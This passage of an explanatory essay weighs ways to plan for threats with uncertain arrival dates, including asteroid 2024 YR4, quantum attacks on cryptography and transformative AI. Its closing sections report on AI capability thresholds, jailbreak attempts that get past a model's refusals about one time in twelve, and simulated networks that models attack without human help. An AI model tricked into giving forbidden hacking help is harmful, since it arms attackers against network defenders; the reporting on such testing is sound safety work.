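| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Unlike a 10% date, these thresholds refer to the chance that an impact happens at all, because astronomers can calculate when an asteroid would strike but may not know whether it will. Authorities use them to decide when to begin work, not when to finish it. The slowest work has the lowest threshold and the longest horizon. Space agencies begin at 1% because they may need decades to send a probe and then a deflection mission. Ground planners can wait for 10%, when astronomers can also say more about where the asteroid might fall.

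A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first warning outside an exercise, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance of impact at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

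According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), NASA then notified the US emergency management agency, the State Department, the Space Force and other parts of government, and the United Nations passed the warning to its member states. Astronomers also obtained time on some of Earth's largest telescopes and the James Webb Space Telescope, and observatories eventually published more than 500 observations.

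Agencies did not begin formal mission planning, although the asteroid had probably crossed that threshold too. SMPAG met on 31 January and decided it was too early to act. On 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6%, it judged specific mission recommendations premature. Its thresholds are advisory, and its members expected much better data before the asteroid faded from view in the spring. Waiting until then would have used about three months of the almost eight years before the possible impact.

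The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell as new observations reduced uncertainty about the orbit. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on 24 February, put it at 0.004%. By then IAWN had also decided to notify governments next if the chance rose above 10%, the threshold for ground planning, or fell below 1%.

The agencies could safely pause because they knew when better information would come and that a short delay would do little harm. They could not have waited for the asteroid's next return in 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on a search for older images of the asteroid, describes that as too late to prepare a deflection mission. Even a quick start might have failed, because although NASA engineers calculated that a probe launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in early 2027, the engineer who led the analysis told Borzych that nobody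 can yet prepare such a mission that fast. If the asteroid had faded from view with its chance of impact still at 3%, the agencies would have had no new data for three years and would have had to decide about a mission without it.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Critics can fairly say that nobody derived the 10% or 1% threshold from first principles. *2024 YR4* calls the Torino Scale, which astronomers use to rank asteroid hazards from 0 to 10, "semi-arbitrary". SMPAG describes its 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late, and as a figure that people and governments can understand. These are sensible reasons to choose a low round number, but they would support 2% almost as well.

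Choosing a central date also means accepting an arbitrary level of risk. A planner who aims for the most likely year in the invented forecast accepts a 21.5% chance of being late, a figure set only by where the peak falls. Wiggers makes the same point when he urges organisations to state their risk tolerance openly instead of choosing it by default through inaction. If a planner states a 10% tolerance explicitly, colleagues can at least challenge it.

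The choice of tolerance may also matter less than it seems. On the invented forecast, raising the tolerance from 1% to 20% moves the deadline by only four years, from the beginning of 2028 to the beginning of 2032, because the probability climbs steeply in between. On a flat forecast, with a 2% chance in each year from 2027 to 2046, the same change moves the deadline by ten years, from the beginning of 2027 to the beginning of 2037. A planner with a flat forecast therefore has more reason to work out the tolerance from the actual costs.

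### Can planners make any threat urgent?

An advocate could imagine a small chance of almost any disaster arriving soon, then ask whether the audience is completely sure it won't. Valsorda's bet, taken on its own, would equally support preparing for an alien invasion. His defence is that credible experts are warning of an imminent danger. Those warnings have to justify a probability above the planner's tolerance, not just show that the danger is possible.

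Almost no asteroids meet the thresholds. Asteroids reach level 1 on the Torino Scale two or three times a year, and further observations usually lower them to 0. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), astronomers had observed almost 45,000 asteroids, and 2024 YR4 was the first to meet the criteria for a warning. Apophis, a larger asteroid, reached a 2.7% chance of impact in 2004, before the criteria existed. Borzych found that participants in exercises had traditionally begun planning a response at level 1, which proved premature in a real case.

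Astronomers calculate those probabilities from measured positions, and three centres check one another's results. Forecasts of a CRQC or transformative AI rest on judgement, so an advocate has more room to choose a figure that meets the threshold. An advocate can also adjust the other inputs. If Hepburn had allowed eight years for implementation instead of five, the working target would have moved from 2026 to the middle of 2024. Nichols and Zeckhauser's warning that cautious assumptions multiply applies here. Planners can reduce the danger by using their best estimates for the forecast and the lead time and putting all their caution into *p*, where others can see it.

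### Warning fatigue

Threshold planning produces many false alarms by design. As in the earlier example of ten unrelated threats, about nine in ten deadlines set at the 10% risk level will pass without incident. That is a higher rate than for US tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false alarms according to *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019).

There is some evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. It found, as quoted in The Week's *The problem with crying wolf about the weather*, that with everything else equal, tornadoes kill and injure more people where more of the warnings are false. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. However, *The Visual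 Language of Tornado Warnings*, a thesis on warnings that show probabilities, found no support in its data for fears of over-warning.

People hear tornado warnings more often than they face preparation deadlines. A family in a stormy region may have to take shelter several times a year, while a company migrates its cryptography once. The tornado research therefore applies only loosely to a single deadline announced years ahead. It applies better to a deadline that keeps moving, or to an official who receives urgent deadlines for a dozen threats.

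Openness seems to limit the scepticism that false alarms cause. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) agrees that frequent false alarms make people less likely to act over time, but advises agencies to counter this by being transparent. The European Space Agency did this with asteroid 2024 YR4, advising its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. At least one newspaper redrew the map of possible impact sites to include extra countries, but Borzych judged most of the coverage factual and the communication generally successful. NASA commissioned that review, so the agency was partly assessing its own work.

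Explaining the odds may not be enough where people already distrust the authorities. In April 2026 forecasters issued a red warning across New Zealand's North Island because they were unsure of the track and strength of a former tropical cyclone, Vaianu. Some councils in Hawke's Bay declared emergencies, but one mayor refused and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) argues that disputes like this do more to reduce trust in institutions than to make people tired of warnings. An agency that sets an early deadline where trust is low may have to defend its competence and motives as well as its forecast.

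## The case for weighing every possible date

Most-likely-date planning and threshold planning each use one date from a forecast, while a third approach uses every date. For each period, the planner estimates the probability that the threat will arrive then and the leverage of preparation, meaning how much a unit of effort would improve the outcome if the threat did arrive then. The planner multiplies the two to decide how much effort to spend preparing for each period. An unlikely early date can therefore get more effort than a likelier late one, but not all of it. Most of the writing on this approach concerns AI.

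### From disagreement to a broad forecast

In an essay for Forethought, Ord points out that well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, even though nearly all of them have moved their dates earlier as evidence came in. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong. Ord thinks this is hard to justify, because when two people are equally well informed, each will be the more accurate one about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. Ord concludes that a forecast should cover a broad range of years.

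Averaging experts' dates reduces their forecasts to a single date and hides how far apart they are. Suppose one expert is sure that a threat will arrive in 2030 and another is equally sure of 2044. A planner who cannot tell which of them is right should give each year a 50% chance. The average date is 2037, a year that both experts rule out.

Ord adds that the experts are unsure too. He compared Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast with those of Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil and found that the three overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. If experts came to agree closely, the same reasoning would support a narrower forecast, and planners could still weigh its dates the same way.

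Planning for a single date neglects other plausible dates. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next and 37% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term. They would do nothing about AI arriving in the current term, when people are least ready, and would give up slow projects, such as founding a research field, that could be valuable if AI arrives after the next term. Threshold planning can fail in a similar way. Someone who insisted on finishing all work by 2027, Kokotajlo's 10% date, would drop every slower project, despite a 72% chance that AI arrives after the current term.

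Uncertainty can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Ord expects that many government ministers, when they hear that experts disagree, will choose whichever credible date suits them and carry on as before. In a July 2026 interview, he extended his volcano example. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if it plans only for evacuation and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks.

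In the same interview, Ord warned against choosing the plan that minimises regret. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived in the fourth year of a five-year project and made it useless, so they choose something quicker. He said that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong. In the essay he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing the book is better than doing a quick project if a book that arrives in time would do more than 1.25 times as much good. Ord observed that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

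The forecast still matters. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI arrives before 2028 at up to 65%. If the chance that AI arrives first were that high, the book would have to do nearly three times as much good as the quick project. Counting the years after 2027 would raise that multiple further.

### Probability times leverage

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the threat arrives in period *t*, and *L*(*t*) the leverage of effort aimed at that period. A unit of that effort is worth *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*) on average. In the invented forecast, the threat has a 4% chance of arriving in 2030 and an 8% chance of arriving in 2034. If effort aimed at 2030 has three times the leverage of effort aimed at 2034, the products are in the ratio 12 to 8, so 2030 deserves more work even though the threat is less likely to arrive then.

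Effort should be spread across periods because extra work usually brings diminishing returns. The first ten researchers on a problem find the easy improvements, and the next ten achieve less. If each doubling of effort brings the same improvement, the best plan divides effort among the periods in proportion to *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*). If returns diminish more slowly, the best plan concentrates more on the periods with the highest products. If returns did not diminish at all, the best plan would put everyone on the period with the highest product, which would mean planning for one date.

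The main dispute is over which dates have the most leverage. Ord's older paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, lists competing considerations. People are short-sighted about distant problems, which favours waiting until a problem is near, but some work has to happen in sequence, so it has to start early.

### Reasons to favour early dates

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. More people will probably work on these risks in future, and each will add less than the one before. People who start in the 2030s can still help if AI arrives in 2040, but only those already at work can help if it arrives in 2028. Cotton-Barratt therefore suspected that people were investing too little in preparing for early AI, even though he considered it relatively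 unlikely.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case in a reply to Ord's essay. He agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival, for these reasons:

- Few people are preparing for early arrival, so each one makes more difference.
- The situation is easier to foresee. If AI arrives soon, the leading companies, technical methods and politicians will probably be much the same as today's.
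- The risk is higher when AI arrives early, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier situations.
- Work aimed at early arrival should remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

But higher risk does not always mean higher leverage. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes how reasoning about leverage can lead people to opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well may expect most disasters to follow unusually early arrival, and should focus on preventing those. If they instead think disaster is very likely, they may see real hope only in late arrival, and should focus on making the most of it.

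Delaney links the second view to a logistic model, in which each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The effect of a little extra effort is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, so effort matters most when the two are equal. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if AI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. The products are 0.25 and 0.09, so effort aimed at early arrival is nearly three times as useful. If the chances of disaster are instead 95% and 50%, the products are about 0.05 and 0.25, so effort aimed at late arrival is about five times as useful. Two people may therefore disagree about leverage because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

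Delaney also points out that people who prepare for early arrival will have time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be slow, while people who prepare for late arrival won't have that time if AI comes early. The exception is work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. Delaney finds the reasons for favouring early dates a bit stronger and suggests focusing on roughly the 30% date. In the invented forecast this is 2033, which also happens to be the most likely year. He calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh every date.

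### MacAskill and Taylor's three dates

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor challenge the preference for early dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research without human help:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and progress may then be very fast. Governments have done little to prepare, and safety organisations have money that they have not had time to spend.
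- **End of 2035.** The world has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level. An American company or government project probably leads, but China may do so.
- **End of 2045.** China and the US are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to work out a strategy, but they may have less influence over whoever is in charge.

If a threat arrives later, the resources for preparing have more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. However, governments and other newcomers would also have more time to act, which would leave less for the community to add.

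MacAskill and Taylor think people often overlook another part of leverage, the value of the future they are trying to save. Preventing an AI takeover achieves more if people then build a good world. To compare the dates, MacAskill and Taylor assume that almost all the value lies in reaching a nearly ideal future, and estimate the chances of meeting four conditions for it. They estimate each chance assuming that AI has not taken over and that the conditions in the rows above are met. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

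| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in refining their values and bargaining with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
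| All four together | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

The two differ by a factor of three to five on the chance of meeting all four conditions, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. Comparing dates requires only the ratios, on which they are closer. Taylor makes the future 29% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill makes it 54% more valuable. Both also put 2035 ahead of 2045, by 93% and 58%. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 16%, which would reduce the 93% to 75%.)

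These ratios show how much more early work must reduce risk to be worth choosing. Suppose someone could reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. On these figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, preparing for 2027 is better only if they could reduce the chance by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points should AI arrive that year. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. They advise funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly.

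Work on making the future better after a takeover has been avoided is different because its value depends on the chance that humans avoid one, which MacAskill and Taylor think is higher when AI arrives later. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work, such as preventing coups that use AI, focus on dates like 2045. Greenblatt said he sympathized most with this counterargument, but he was not persuaded that even this work has more leverage when AI arrives late.

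The numbers are weak evidence for any particular year. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of them as guesses, and say that 2027 could easily have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. Their figures for 2045 also depend heavily on the view that China is more likely to lead by then and that power is more likely to fall to a few people there. Their broader point doesn't depend on the numbers, because reducing a risk is worth more when there is more to save.

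### When donors should spend

MacAskill takes the argument about money further in a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They discuss the case for large donors to save most of their money until an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Their investments might grow 10 to 100 times, and capable AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. On this view, the arrival of advanced AI is not a deadline for spending. MacAskill worries that the argument could fail if donors can only learn to give well through years of practice.

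Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might spend 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%. Other future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. In Carol N's example, a donor could supply half of the year's funding by giving $1 billion now. If the donor waits until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, others may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be about 1%. Early grants also give new organisations time to grow and donors time to learn what works.

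The example assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of total giving. A smaller share could still do more good if problems remain on which $10 billion would achieve much more than $1 billion does today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a toy model to illustrate how much the answer depends on the forecast. The best plan in the model is to spend 5% a year for the first decade if AI is about a decade away, but nothing for 50 years if the median is 100 years away.

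### A calculation with multipliers

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, puts numbers on leverage for someone deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The author, who posts under that username, was writing for the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The student would enrol from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028 and would afterwards be 40% more effective each year, until the benefit ended after 2036.

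If the student plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The degree makes each year of work 1.4 times as effective, so five years with it equal seven without, and the two options are tied.

Instead of using a single date, tlevin asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some may come before AI reaches a given ability, and others afterwards. Greenblatt, whom tlevin consulted, endorsed a rough split of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The midpoint of that split falls in 2033–2036, which is later than his forecast for full automation of AI research. He gives that a 50% chance of happening by about March 2031.

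The next step is to multiply each share by leverage. For the same reasons that Greenblatt gave, tlevin uses a multiplier of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and one third after 2036:

1. The weighted shares are 15 × 3 = 45, 25 × 1 = 25, 20 × 1 = 20 and 40 ÷ 3 = 13.3.
2. They add up to 103.3.
3. Dividing each by this total gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

The period before 2029 therefore rises from 15% of the weight to 44%, and the period after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%. The multipliers have little behind them. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and tlevin says they may be "totally wrong". Other choices give very different results:

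| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

The weight before 2029 ranges from 3% to 59%, although the forecast never changes. Including MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the future's value would matter less. If their three dates stand for the early, middle and late periods, the 44% falls to about 40% on Taylor's figures and 35% on MacAskill's. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's split may already take some of that value into account.

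The weights also give the best split of effort only if each doubling of effort adds the same amount of benefit. If doubling the benefit takes four times the effort, returns diminish more slowly, and the best plan puts about 63% of the effort into the period before 2029.

A particular decision can be less sensitive to the leverage estimates than the weights are. Without leverage, the student who skips the degree can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units of important decisions by the end of 2036. The student who takes it misses the first 15 but has 1.4 times as much influence over the other 45, for a total of 63, so the degree is slightly better. With tlevin's multipliers, the early period is worth 45 instead of 15, and skipping the degree wins by 90 to 63. The two choices are equal when the early multiplier is 1.2, so the student only needs to know whether early leverage is more than about 20%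 higher, not whether it is two, three or five times higher.

### One deadline or a portfolio

A planner who weighs every date still ends up with threshold planning when the work is a single job that protects nobody until it is finished. Replacing the signatures on one system is close to such a job. The planner has to choose one finishing date and cannot aim part of the job at 2030 and part at 2040.

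Suppose that being late causes a loss of 100 units, however late the job is. Under the invented forecast, finishing by the start of 2033 leaves a 21.5% chance of being late, so the expected loss is 21.5 units. Finishing by the start of 2031 reduces it to 7.5. The earlier deadline is better if working faster adds a loss of 5 units, for a total of 12.5, but worse if it adds 20, for a total of 27.5. Although the planner has considered every possible arrival date, the forecast affects the answer only through the cumulative probability at each deadline, as in threshold planning. The losses from lateness and faster work now determine how much risk to accept.

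The approaches differ when many people can divide the work and different dates call for different preparations. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change. Large effects within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions, and would call for different preparations. In AI, Delaney suggests that work on policy inside AI companies can matter even if AI arrives very soon, while work on Chinese domestic policy matters more if it arrives later. US government policy matters on almost any date. A single deadline for all this work would be too late for some of it and rule out the rest.

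Different people can prepare for different dates, so no one has to prepare for all of them. Delaney would have staff at AI companies and in key government posts focus on very early arrival, and school pupils focus on late arrival, even if they all believed the same forecast. Ord likewise recommends that people who can achieve something now keep doing it, while those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years take it. If everyone instead chose the period with the highest weight, nobody would prepare for the others.

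The right choice for a newcomer therefore depends on what others are already doing. If 44% of effort should ideally go to the period before 2029, but 60% of the field already works on it, a newcomer should prepare for a later date, even though the early period has the highest weight. Ord suspects that the world does too little to prepare for early AI, and that people already working on AI safety may do too little for late AI. By contrast, tlevin isn't sure that the field's division of effort is far from the calculated weights. Delaney suggests that someone measure that division. Until then, even accurate multipliers would not show which period needs more people.

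A portfolio still needs a deadline for each part. The town beside the volcano can divide its budget between an evacuation plan and earthworks, but an unfinished evacuation plan may save nobody. The town should set an early finishing date for the plan and a later one for the earthworks, basing each on how much risk the town will accept and how long the work takes.

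## The case for waiting for warning signs

The town beside the volcano could also leave its deadlines open and start digging when instruments detect rising magma. Planners who take this approach decide when to act by watching how a threat progresses, instead of setting a date in advance. Many organisations already treat quantum computers this way, often without having decided to. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who sells advice on the subject, complains in PostQuantum's *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) that most organisations he talks to are still "monitoring". They want clearer signals first, perhaps a quantum computer that factors a real RSA key.

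Information usually improves as a threat gets closer. The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell sharply within a week of its peak, and an agency that had started building a spacecraft at the peak would have wasted its money. Waiting also saves the cost of defences against threats that never arrive. If a defence costs 100 units and the threat has a 40% chance of ever arriving, building it only after a reliable sign costs 40 units on average, compared with 100 for building it now.

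Waiting for a warning sign can also let people agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. Colleagues who disagree about whether a CRQC will arrive in 2030 or 2050 can still agree to act when a quantum computer passes a particular test.

### How much warning is enough

Waiting works only if the warning time, which is the time between a reliable sign and the arrival date, is longer than the lead time. The gardener with the tomatoes needs ten minutes and gets several hours' notice of frost. An organisation with a four-year migration needs more than four years' warning, plus the months it takes to notice the sign, believe it and approve a budget.

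Secret data needs more warning still. By Mosca's inequality, the warning time must cover the secrecy period as well as the migration.

Because of this condition, a planner who waits still has to forecast how long after the sign the threat will arrive, though not the date itself. In the example above, suppose that being caught unprepared costs a further 1,000 units, and let *q* be the chance that the sign comes too late. Waiting then costs 0.4 × (100 + 1,000*q*), or 40 + 400*q*, on average. This is less than the cost of acting now only if *q* is below 15%.

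### The largest number factored so far

RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could do this quickly, so sceptics often judge the threat by the largest number one has factored. There has been almost no progress on this measure. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) list 15 in 2001, 21 in 2012 and a failed attempt at 35 in 2019. They mocked these records by matching them with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog that factored both 15 and 21 by barking three times.

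Their serious complaint is that researchers choose numbers or methods that make the answer easy to find. One group reported factoring numbers as long as real RSA keys, but the two factors of each number were only 2 or 6 apart. Anyone could find them by taking a square root, which would take the 1981 computer about 16.5 seconds. In other experiments, the designers used the answer to simplify the circuits (sequences of quantum operations).

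Craig Gidney, who works on quantum algorithms at Google, accepts much of this criticism and doesn't count the factoring of 21 either. But Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, explains that 21 is far harder than it looks. Shor's method carries out a series of multiplications, keeping only the remainder after division by the number to be factored. Starting from 2, each multiplier is the square of the one before, again reduced to a remainder:

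| | Factoring 15 | Factoring 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4 |
| Multiplications by 1, which need no work | 6 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Operations linking two qubits | About 20 | 2,405 |

When a quantum computer factors 15, only two of the multiplications are by a number other than 1. The first takes almost no computation, and the other just swaps some bits around. Nearly every multiplication needed to factor 21 takes a lot of computation. Quantum computers could therefore have become a hundred times better since 2001 without setting a genuine new factoring record.

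Longer calculations also need a lower error rate. Engineers can achieve this with error correction, which uses many physical qubits to store a single, more reliable qubit. Gidney thinks this could multiply the number of qubits by another hundred, so that factoring 21 would take about ten thousand times the resources of factoring 15.

Once error correction works, however, adding qubits improves reliability very quickly. In *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (2025), Gidney gives the results of four experiments by one research group, now at Google, that stored a single ordinary bit on a quantum chip:

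| Year | Qubits used | Half-life of the stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

In Gidney's simple model, the lifetime is *C* × *λ*^*q*, where *C* is a constant, *λ* measures the quality of the qubits and *q* is their number. If *λ* is 2 and the number of qubits doubles each year from 4 to 8, 16 and 32, the lifetime grows from 16*C* to 256*C*, 65,536*C* and about 4.3 billion *C*. Steady growth in the hardware therefore produces very little for years and then an enormous jump in lifetime.

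Four experiments are too few to establish that formula, and the leap in 2024 came mainly from protecting the chip against cosmic rays. Storing an ordinary bit is also easier than storing a qubit, which can suffer a second kind of error. Gidney still expects the same pattern for qubits, with each fourfold increase in their number squaring the error rate, so that 0.1% becomes one in a million and then one in a trillion. He thinks the quality problem will be solved within five years, but he treats the number of qubits and their speed as separate barriers, so a sudden jump in reliability would not immediately produce a CRQC.

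In the comments on *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson likens demanding that a quantum computer factor a slightly larger number to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. A bomb needs a critical mass of material, so the physicists could not work up to a large explosion through a series of tiny ones. A better measure of their progress would have been how much uranium and plutonium they had produced.

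The comparison is imperfect, because a quantum computer with working error correction could factor numbers of many sizes between 15 and a real RSA key, so the public might see a run of new records before the dangerous one. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that such a machine would run Shor's method before the next US presidential election, even if only on the number 15. He expected larger numbers to follow smoothly but said, in a post collected with *Before we start on quantum* (2026), that he didn't know how fast. An organisation that needs four years to prepare therefore cannot safely wait even for a genuine factoring of 15.

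Both researchers recommend watching the hardware instead, including how accurately it performs operations on two qubits and whether error correction improves as the machines grow. By those measures, the warning has already come, and a planner who was waiting for it would have started by now. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson noted that several types of machine had passed 99.9% accuracy by the end of 2025, which is at or above the level error correction needs in theory.

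### Experts who stop publishing

Waiting also assumes that the people who see the signs will publish them. In the same December 2025 post, Aaronson recalled that Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained nuclear fission in *Nature* in February 1939. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson expected that researchers who estimate what it would take to break today's cryptography would also stop publishing those estimates at some point, and said they might already have.

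Google took a step in that direction three months later. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that Google had found a more efficient circuit for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. After talking to the US government, Google withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof showed that the hidden circuit had passed the checks in a public program, which ran it on 9,024 test cases and verified that it stayed within stated limits on qubits and operations. Wiggers, at PQShield, took this to confirm that the point Aaronson described had passed, and warned that future advances might come without any announcement.

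The secret lasted about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published an open design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explained that Google's own earlier papers contained the key ideas. Gidney, who found Google's improvement, now thinks researchers should publish openly, because announcing a secret attracts people who want to uncover it, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He also reported that another researcher had found bugs in the proof's public code, since fixed, that could have let invalid circuits pass. Cryptographers had already told Aaronson that decades of experience favoured publication.

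Academic secrets of this kind may not last long, but even a short delay shortens the warning. Gidney made his discovery about nine months before Google announced it. A government that secretly built a CRQC would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders could not reproduce its hardware from old papers. Threats can also come from sources nobody is monitoring. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some current cryptography.

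At the end of April 2026, Aaronson used *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* to try to give the public an unmistakable sign. He reported that hardware and error-correction experts whose judgement he trusts more than his own expected a quantum computer able to break deployed cryptography to be possible by around 2029. He acknowledged that they might be too optimistic and described himself as "not a timing guy". He also reported that the companies building these machines had no plans to slow down so that defenders could catch up. The companies argue that it is better for mostly American companies to build one first, openly, than for Chinese or Russian intelligence to do so in secret.

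PostQuantum gives three to five years as a typical migration time for a large company. A company that began work on the day of Aaronson's warning would finish between spring 2029 and spring 2031. If the experts are right, only the fastest companies will be ready in time, and a transition as slow as those in NIST's historical range would finish far too late. Aaronson's warning is also a forecast, so an organisation that waits for trusted experts to warn it still relies on a forecast made by other people.

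### Capability thresholds in AI

AI developers have adopted safety rules based on waiting for warning signs. In a typical framework, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, sets a level for each and tests new models against those levels. When a model reaches a level, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Because a test result triggers this requirement, the developer does not need to predict the year in which a model will reach the level.

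OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for hacking if it could help with complex intrusions or create attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The level above that is "Critical". In December 2025 the company warned that coming models might reach High, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' scores in hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as Critical.

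A developer can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, but an organisation waiting for a CRQC cannot delay the CRQC's arrival. The framework can therefore work even when progress is fast, as long as the developer tests in time and accepts the delay. OpenAI also began preparing safeguards before its December warning came true, though these safeguards are still incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past its refusals, though OpenAI also monitors risky accounts.

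People defending ordinary computer networks have no such control over the timing. They have to prepare for whatever models attackers can obtain.

### Eight months between two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate weakness. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest range.

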